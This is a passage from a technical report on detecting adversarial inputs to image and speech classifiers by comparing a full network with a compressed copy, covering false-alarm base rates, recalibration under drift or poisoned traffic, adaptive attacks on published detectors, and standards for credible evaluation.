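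If the full model is less accurate for some users, they will probably see more false alarms. Suppose a compressed copy changes the label on 2.2% of the inputs that the full model gets right and 18% of those it gets wrong. The false-positive rate would be 3.0% for users for whom the full model is 95% accurate, and 5.4% for users for whom it is 80% accurate. The second group might be people with an unusual accent or an old camera. They would get more wrong answers and more refusals, so the operator should measure the false-positive rate separately for the groups that matter.

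### When an alarm on a mistake is useful

A false alarm on a clean input can still be useful if the model misclassified that input, because the alarm flags a wrong answer. The share of false alarms that do this depends on the copy. The ONNX Runtime copy of ResNet-50 would have raised about 320 false alarms, of which about 206 (64%) were on photographs that the full model had misclassified. In the estimate for mutation testing above, only about 27% of the false alarms are on misclassified inputs, and the rest would interrupt correct answers.

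Whether an alarm on a clean input is useful also depends on how the operator responds. A clinic that sends flagged scans to a radiologist benefits from catching mistakes of any kind, but a service that blocks the sender gains nothing by blocking an honest customer whose photograph was hard to classify. An operator who mainly wants to find mistakes should try the full model's confidence first, since it did almost as well as the best quantised copy in Khan and T's tests.

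When evaluating a detector, it helps to report two rates separately. The share of all clean inputs that raise an alarm measures the detector as a defence against attackers. The share of alarms that fall on wrong answers, whether or not an attack caused them, measures it as a check on the model. Combining the two rates, as Wang and colleagues do, makes it hard to judge either.

### A million inputs a day

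Attacks on most systems are probably rare, and when they are, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, ten of them adversarial, and its detector has the 88% detection rate and 6% false-positive rate that DNNShield achieved on ResNet50. On an average day, the detector catches 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 attacks and raises 0.06 × 999,990 ≈ 60,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 6,800 is a real attack.

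If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Half the alarms are genuine when f = πd/(1 − π). Here that is 8.8/999,990, or 0.00088%, which is one false alarm in about 114,000 clean inputs. Every row of the table uses a detection rate of 88%. In practice, raising the threshold would lower the detection rate, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

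| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 0.015% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.00088% | 9 | 50% |

No detector described so far has shown a false-positive rate close to the one in the last row. Confirming a rate that low would take about 340,000 clean inputs without a single alarm. A detector that flags label mismatches would raise about 1,300 false alarms a day even with the 16-bit copy of ResNet-50 in Rane's tests, which changed only 0.13% of the labels.

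A larger share of alarms is genuine where attacks are more common. If 1% of the million inputs were adversarial, the same detector would raise 8,800 genuine alarms and 59,400 false ones, so about 13% of its alarms would be genuine. False alarms are also easier to tolerate when a system responds to them instead of a person. The system could run a slower, more reliable check on the 6% of inputs that it flags, using a fraction of the computation needed to check everything.

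Counting alarms per client helps detect attackers who need many attempts. At a false alarm rate of 6%, a client who sends 100 clean inputs should raise about six alarms. The chance of 20 or more would be about two in a million if alarms were independent, but they are not, because one client may send only dark or blurred photographs and raise an alarm on a third of them. A high count is a reason to look at that client's inputs, but it does not prove an attack.

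### When the inputs change

The false-positive rate measured before deployment holds only while the inputs resemble those used to measure it. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. The original network classified 55.5% of them correctly, an 8-bit version 54.2%, a 6-bit version 47.7% and a 4-bit version 48.0%. The 4-bit version was made with a different quantisation method, which may explain why it did no worse than the 6-bit one.

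Deng and colleagues measured accuracy, not disagreement, but the gap in accuracy between two versions is the minimum share of inputs on which they disagree. On these photographs, the original must disagree with the 8-bit version on at least 1.3% and with the 6-bit version on at least 7.8%. The real figures are probably much higher, since the right answers that compression loses and gains cancel out here too. Some of the gap would exist on undamaged photographs as well, though Deng and colleagues report that corruption reduces accuracy more as the number of bits falls. For a linear model, they prove that the extra error from quantisation under such a change is proportional to 1/2²ⁿ, where n is the number of bits, so removing one bit quadruples it.

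The accuracy gap between the 6-bit and 8-bit versions depends on the kind of corruption. The 6-bit version was 11.9 points less accurate on photographs with Gaussian noise, but only 2.0 points less accurate on brightened photographs. A camera that produces more noise at night could therefore raise the false alarm rate every evening.

Results for 8-bit copies are more reassuring. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) trained ResNets on pictures of office objects from one source, such as Amazon's website, and tested them on pictures from another, such as a webcam. The 8-bit versions were more robust to the change than pruned networks or small networks trained to imitate large ones. Heavy pruning was particularly damaging. A ResNet-152 pruned to 4.5 million parameters averaged only 20% accuracy on the new sources,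 while a ResNet-18 pruned to the same size averaged 66%. A heavily pruned copy of a large network could therefore work as a detector on pictures from the original source but raise false alarms on a large share of clean pictures from a new one.

False alarms would increase even if the compressed copy handled changed inputs as well as before, because the full model makes more mistakes on them. The example of the two groups of users used made-up false-positive rates of 2.2% when the full model is right and 18% when it is wrong. With those rates, the overall false-positive rate is 3.8% when the model is 90% accurate, and it would rise to 9.2% if accuracy fell to 55.5%.

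### When the software or hardware changes

Converting the same network again can also shift the scores. The last column of the converter table shows that two copies that differed only in the sample images used to set their 8-bit grids disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the original. The new copy might flag different photographs even if its false-positive rate is the same as the old one's. If the detector uses a graded score, the old threshold may no longer give the intended rate.

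New hardware can have a similar effect. Rane summarises an experiment by Shin (2026), who ran 32-bit and 8-bit versions of one network on seven classes of hardware. The 32-bit version gave the same labels on all of them. The 8-bit version kept its accuracy, but its labels matched across two devices only when both used the same routine for integer arithmetic. An operator who calibrates the detector on a server may therefore have the wrong threshold for phones.

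Rane suggests a quick check for conversions, which compares the labels before and after conversion on the 200 inputs where the original model has the smallest margins. Any difference raises an alarm. The check caught all 46 conversions that altered at least 0.5% of the labels, and raised no alarm on the 35 exact ones. The small margins make it sensitive. The LiteRT copy of ResNet-50 changed the labels of 51 of the 200 chosen images but only 10 of 200 random ones. A detector's operator could use the same inputs to compare a new copy with the old one, and recalculate the threshold if any label changed. Graded scores might shift even if no label changes, so it is safer to compare them too.

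The full model may also change, since companies often develop a network at 32 bits and later serve a quantised version. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, warn that thresholds set at full precision may then be wrong, because quantisation shifts the outputs even on inputs the model still classifies correctly. The five backdoor defences they tested succeeded in two of ten trials at 32 bits and in none of ten at 8 bits.

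These trials don't measure how far a threshold moves. Both successes came from one defence, Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients to search for the smallest trigger that produces each class. At 8 bits, the search returned a trigger of exactly the same size for every class, which suggests that it had stopped working. A detector that compares outputs needs no gradients and wouldn't fail this way. STRIP, the defence most like such a detector, sets its threshold from clean inputs, but it had already missed the backdoors at 32 bits. Pandey and Ye's advice to test a defence on the exact configuration that will run in production still applies.

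The detector would fail most completely if engineers replaced the full model with the same 8-bit version that serves as the copy. The two outputs would then always be identical, so the detector would never raise another alarm.

### Watching the alarm rate

The operator should therefore investigate an unusual fall in the alarm rate just as much as a rise. With a million clean inputs a day and a false-positive rate of 6%, the daily number of alarms would have a standard deviation of about 240 if the inputs were independent. The actual number varies more because of weekends, seasons and large customers, so the operator should learn the normal range from the first few weeks. A common rule is to investigate any day when the number of alarms is more than three standard deviations from the average.

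The nine genuine alarms from the earlier example would be too few to notice within this variation. Watching the overall alarm rate reveals changes in the inputs, software faults and very large attacks, but not a handful of adversarial inputs.

To find out why the rate changed, the operator can rerun a stored set of clean inputs through both networks. If their scores differ from the recorded ones, a model, a program or the hardware has changed. If the scores are the same, the new inputs must be different. A new camera or a change of season tends to move the whole distribution of scores, including the median, whereas an attack mostly adds high scores from a few clients. Neither sign is conclusive, because an attacker can spread inputs over many accounts, and a new camera at one large customer can raise the scores from that client alone.

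### Recalibrating on traffic that may contain attacks

The operator can recalculate the threshold from the stored clean inputs when the model, its compressed copy or the hardware changes. If the system starts receiving different kinds of inputs, the stored ones no longer represent them, and the operator has to collect new clean inputs. Recent traffic is the obvious source, but it may contain attacks.

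With a calibration set of 1,000 inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth largest score. The table assumes that every attack scores higher than every clean input, so a threshold set on clean inputs alone would catch every attack. It shows what happens when some of the 1,000 inputs are attacks of the same kind.

| Attacks among the 1,000 | Expected false-positive rate | Detection rate for that attack |
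|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 48% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 10% |

Detection starts to get worse when the share of attacks exceeds the target rate. With 20 attacks, the tenth largest score comes from an attack of about average strength, so the detector misses half of later attacks, and its low alarm rate would look like an improvement.

If ten in a million inputs are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. The danger is that someone could flood the system with high-scoring inputs while the operator is collecting data. These inputs don't have to fool the full model. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, searched for such inputs with access to both an image classifier and its compressed copy. They tested a ResNet-18 and a pruned version with the same accuracy,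 95.80%. Among 50,000 altered images, they found almost 2,000 on which the original kept its label and the pruned version changed it.

Leaving out every input that the current detector flags is an unsafe remedy, because each recalibration then raises the false-positive rate. If the detector flags the top 1% and the operator recalibrates on the rest, the new threshold also flags the top 1% of what remains, for a total of almost 2%. After ten such rounds, the rate would be over 10%.

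It is safer to limit how many inputs any one client can contribute, to spread the collection over several weeks, and to use trusted sources where they exist, such as the operator's own cameras. The operator can also keep the old threshold alongside the new one for a while and have someone examine the inputs that only one of them flags.

A person usually can't see an adversarial change, but can often tell whether the full model's label is right. Keeping only the correctly labelled inputs would remove every successful attack, but it would also remove the clean inputs that the model mislabels. Those cause many of the false alarms, so the resulting threshold would be too low. The operator therefore has to trace where the mislabelled inputs came from and keep the clean ones.

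## Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that compares a full model with its compressed copy measures only how much the two disagree. If an adversarial input leads both networks to the same wrong answer, the detector can't distinguish it from a clean input that both classify correctly. An attacker who knows about the copy can look for a change to the input that fools both networks.

### Shared mistakes

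When the network and its compressed version give identical outputs, the divergence score is 0, whether the outputs are right or wrong. A threshold low enough to flag a score of 0 would flag every input. A larger calibration set doesn't help, and neither does switching from label mismatch to L1 distance or KL divergence, which are also 0 for identical outputs.

The attacker only needs a score below the threshold, so the two outputs don't have to be identical. In the cat example from the first section, the threshold was 0.50 and the full model gave the altered photograph 0.81 for dog, 0.15 for cat and 0.04 for fox. Suppose a different alteration produces the same output from the full model, but the compressed copy returns 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The L1 distance is 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the photograph passes as a dog.

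The full network and its compressed copy share many mistakes even on clean inputs. If the full network is 76% accurate on these inputs and the copy disagrees with it on 4% of them, both give the same wrong label to at least 24% − 4% = 20%. An attacker has the harder task of finding a shared mistake close to a particular input. But the detector's designer makes this easier by choosing a copy that closely matches the full network, to limit false alarms.

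Detectors that alter the input have the same weakness. In 2017, researchers showed that attackers who knew about feature squeezing could fool the classifier without triggering the detector.

### Speech recognition at three precisions

Pizarro and colleagues tested their speech detector, precision-varying prediction, against attackers who knew about it. They used 100 German recordings and three CTC models, and every attack produced exactly the sentence the attacker wanted. They also tested DistriBlock, which measures a model's uncertainty, and two combinations of the methods, each against attacks designed to target it. The table gives the range over the three models. The last column shows how loud the speech is relative to the added noise, so a lower figure means more noise.

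| Detector | AUROC | Speech-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-varying prediction | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.39 to 18.79 |
| DistriBlock | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.50 to 15.34 |
| Both scores combined | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.37 to 10.09 |
| DistriBlock's uncertainty measured at all three precisions | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.54 to 3.57 |

The detector may have done worse than its AUROC of 0.48 suggests. An attack that produces the same sentence in all three formats scores 0, the lowest possible score. If every attack did this, the AUROC would come entirely from ties with clean recordings, which count half. It would be 0.50 if every clean recording also scored 0, and 0.48 if 4% of them scored higher. In that case the detector would catch none of the attacks at any usable threshold, and all its alarms would be false.

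When precision-varying prediction was the only detector, evading it took just 1 to 2.4 dB more noise than ordinary attacks on the same three models, which had signal-to-noise ratios of 18.96 to 20.04 dB. At 18 dB, the speech has about 63 times the power of the noise.

The combined detectors forced the attacker to add much more noise. At −0.54 dB, the noise is slightly more powerful than the speech. But the attacks still succeeded, and neither combination had a higher AUROC than DistriBlock alone. The adaptive attacks also used a shorter search than the ordinary ones, so a longer search might succeed with less noise.

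Pizarro and colleagues argue that people would easily hear this much noise and so notice the attack. That is plausible at −0.54 dB, although they don't report a listening test. Their argument also depends on somebody listening, and nobody hears a recording uploaded to an automatic transcription service or a call that a machine answers. A voice assistant may also receive a command while its owner is out. Even someone who hears the noise may mistake it for a bad connection, since nothing in it reveals the sentence that the model will transcribe.

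An operator could replace the listener with an automatic noise check. This would stop the noisiest attacks, but it would also reject unaltered recordings made on busy streets and in moving cars. The operator would need to measure the false-positive rate of this check as well, and the attacker could learn about it too.

### DNNShield's own tests

DNNShield, which drops random weights according to the model's confidence, held up better in its developers' tests. Samavatian and colleagues tried four attacks that assumed full knowledge of the design, each with more emphasis on evading detection than the last. DNNShield caught at least 99% of the inputs from the two attacks with the least emphasis on evasion. The table shows results for the other two. If the detection rates cover only inputs that fooled the network, as the text suggests, multiplying the success rate by the share that escaped detection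 gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the network and went undetected.

| Network and attack | Fooled the network | Detected | Fooled it undetected | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, second strongest | 100% | 95% | 5% | 10.1 |
| VGG16, strongest | 58% | 81% | 11% | 41.6 |
| ResNet50, second strongest | 100% | 84% | 16% | 8.5 |
| ResNet50, strongest | 31% | 39% | 19% | 47.0 |

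The distortion is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, a distance of 47.0 corresponds to a typical change of 12% of the brightness range in each value, which is clearly visible in the example images. A distance of 8.5 corresponds to about 2%.

The second strongest attack may matter more than the drop to 39% detection on ResNet50. It fooled the network and evaded the detector in 16% of attempts, almost as often as the strongest attack, with less than a fifth of that attack's distortion. Its distortion was also slightly lower than that of the confident Carlini-Wagner attacks in the main test. Those attacks didn't try to evade the detector, and DNNShield caught them 89% or 98% of the time.

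Samavatian and colleagues also tried attacks that took the random weight-dropping into account. An attack with variable noise never converged on a successful adversarial image, and one with fixed noise also failed. They conclude that DNNShield is robust against attackers who know about it.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. All thirteen were circumvented using only known techniques and simpler attacks than the developers had tried. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

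Two of the thirteen defenses closely resemble the methods in this report. EMPIR combines the answers of image classifiers that use different numerical precisions, from 32 bits down to 4. Temporal Dependency detects attacks on speech recognition by comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Both rely on adversarial inputs affecting two related computations differently, though neither compares a full model with one compressed copy.

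According to Tramèr and colleagues, a common failing is to reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They argue that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, so nobody can automate this kind of test. Samavatian and colleagues based their four attacks on an approach from the Tramèr paper. It is hard to judge from their results alone whether they adapted it well enough.

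DNNShield's strongest attack gives one reason for doubt, because it changed the images four to six times as much as the second strongest but fooled the unprotected networks far less often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to check that an attack succeeds more often when it may change the input more, and that it eventually always succeeds, since an attacker allowed large enough changes could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Some loss of success was to be expected because the attack had two conflicting aims, but a better search might have fooled the networks more often.

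The averages could also understate the danger, because an attacker can make many attempts in private and submit only the best one. Samavatian and colleagues mention that a few of their attempts needed less distortion than the rest.

An outside team would have to attack DNNShield to find out whether it is weak. The evidence on precision-varying prediction is clearer, because a successful attack proves that a defence can fail, even if its own developers ran the test.

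### Keeping the copy secret

Carlini and colleagues argue that a detector's security should not depend on keeping the existence of the compressed copy secret. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

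An ordinary 8-bit copy meets the first condition only in part. The operator can make another with a quick conversion, but then has to recalibrate the threshold. The new copy may also be too similar to the old one to count as a new secret. In Rane's tests, two copies of ResNet-50 made by the same converter with different sample images gave different labels to only 1.60% of the photographs. An attacker who has the full model can run the same converter and get a close imitation of the secret copy.

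The second condition is even harder to meet if the system visibly refuses flagged inputs. A fixed copy always gives the same response to the same input, so an attacker can combine the clues from many refusals. Carlini and colleagues give the simpler example of a system that adds one fixed, secret list of numbers to its outputs. An attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected outputs from the observed ones.

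*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests that any test should assume the attacker can at least query the network and knows its architecture and how its developers trained it, though not necessarily its weights. For a two-network detector, this would mean assuming that the attacker knows the type of compressed copy, even if the copy itself stays on the operator's server.

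Changing the network more heavily could make the compressed copy harder for an attacker to guess. Chen and colleagues start each pruned copy from a random graph, so an attacker who knew the method would still have to guess the graph. But replacing a leaked copy requires retraining, and copies with different graphs may still share many mistakes.

### Choosing the copy at random

The operator can draw a new compressed copy at random for each input instead of keeping one copy secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because the attacker may know every possible copy without knowing which one comes next. The defense assumes that the attacker can't predict the draw and, more importantly, that no single change to the input fools most of the possible copies.

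The second assumption failed for precision-varying prediction. There are only three formats, and the adaptive attacks were made to work in all of them, so picking a format at random would not stop an input that succeeds in all three.

A wider range of compressed copies helps if the copies fail independently. Suppose an adversarial input fools the full model and 80% of the possible copies in the same way. A detector that draws one copy misses the input 80% of the time, while one that draws five and flags any label mismatch misses it 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. But if the attacker finds an input that fools 99% of the copies, five draws still miss it 95% of the time. Widening the range further makes such inputs rarer, but also adds worse copies and causes more false alarms.

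DNNShield drops weights at random, which gives it a much wider range of compressed versions than three formats would. Samavatian and colleagues point out that quantised networks and approximate multipliers make the same errors every time, so an attacker can reproduce them. An attacker cannot be sure of reproducing random errors. But randomness also makes a defence harder to test, because many existing attacks work poorly on random systems. Their own attack failed to converge, which may be due to this difficulty rather than a lack of adversarial inputs.

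Another drawback of randomness is that an attacker can resubmit an input that was caught. If a random detector catches a particular input 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A fixed detector that flags the input once would flag it all 20 times. The random detector would still raise about 19 alarms, so an operator who counts alarms per client should notice the attack.

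Slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* illustrates this with two equally robust defences, one of which takes a second to break and the other ten. The extra time may still matter to an operator whose attackers have little of it, but a claim based on attack time should say so.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference in difficulty between detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them correctly is smaller than it looks. Researchers often turn to detection because it seems easier, since a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input.

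He treats the classifier and the detector as one system that can return a label or refuse. The system is robust on a clean input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct label or refuses. From such a system, one can construct a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2, with at most the same error rate:

1. Run the system on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
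2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of this one for any that the system accepts, and use the label it gives there.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The search in the second step must find an input the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the attacker's input. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the system never accepts an input with a wrong label, so its label is correct.

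The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε.

This gives a way to check claims about detectors. For 14 published detectors, Tramèr estimated a lower limit on the share of inputs handled robustly:

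1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate).

He then compared it with the best known robust classifiers at half the distance. If the detectors' results held against every attack within the stated distance, 12 of the 14 would imply a classifier far better than any then available. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied at least 67% robust accuracy, while the comparison classifier reached 54%. Another detector reportedly caught most attacks on handwritten digits, even though the permitted change exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace a 1 with a genuine 7.

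A builder can apply the same check to a detector that uses a compressed copy. Suppose the detector flags 6% of clean inputs and misses 12% of attacks, and the full model is wrong on 24% of clean inputs. If these rates held against every attack up to some distance, they would imply a classifier with at least 58% robust accuracy at half that distance. If no known classifier has robust accuracy near that level, the detection rate probably holds only for the attacks tested.

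Nobody can run the classifier in the proof efficiently, because searching every input within ε/2 is intractable for a deep network. Detection could therefore still be easier than robust classification in practice. Tramèr thinks this possibility is unlikely to justify the published claims, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers.

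The argument also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement. Limits based on what people can hear would also need to be checked against it.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns the worst attack within a given distance. It implies that robust detection would be about as remarkable as robust classification at half that distance, but not that robust detection is impossible. It also doesn't contradict results claimed only for attackers who don't know about the detector.

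### What a credible evaluation reports

- What the attacker knew. The report should list the full model, the copy, the score and the threshold separately, and justify anything the attacker was not supposed to know.
- The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, not only an AUROC. Carlini and colleagues recommend a full curve, so that readers can choose their own rate.
- The share of all attempts that both fool the full model and escape detection. A low detection rate matters less if few attacks succeed, and a high one can hide a dangerous attack if nearly all attempts fool the model.
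- How much the attack changed the input. Results at several limits are better than a single average, because the operator may tolerate visible damage in one application and not in another.
- Results for high-confidence attacks, because a test that includes only attacks close to the decision boundary will overstate the detection rate.

The table compares the two sets of adaptive tests with this list.

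| | Precision-varying prediction | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | All three number formats | The whole design, but not the random draws |
| Fixed false-positive rate | No, only AUROC | 6%, if the thresholds matched the main test |
| Success and evasion together | No | No, but readers can multiply the two |
| Distortion | Average noise level | Average change, with example images |
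| High-confidence attacks | Not reported | Average probability up to 98%, against 100% for the most confident ordinary attacks |

Carlini and colleagues call protection against attackers who don't know about the defense a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defense will withstand later attacks. That is a fair standard for claiming robustness, but an operator may also face people who run a standard tool on a published model or reuse someone else's adversarial inputs. A detector can still catch many of these attacks, although the share caught by comparison with a simple compressed copy depends heavily on the network and the attack.

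This protection lasts only while attackers don't know about the detector. They could learn of it from a published description of the system or from a series of visible refusals. Logging alarms silently would hide the detector for longer, but the system would then return the wrong answer to each attack it detected, and the operator would have to deal with the consequences afterwards.
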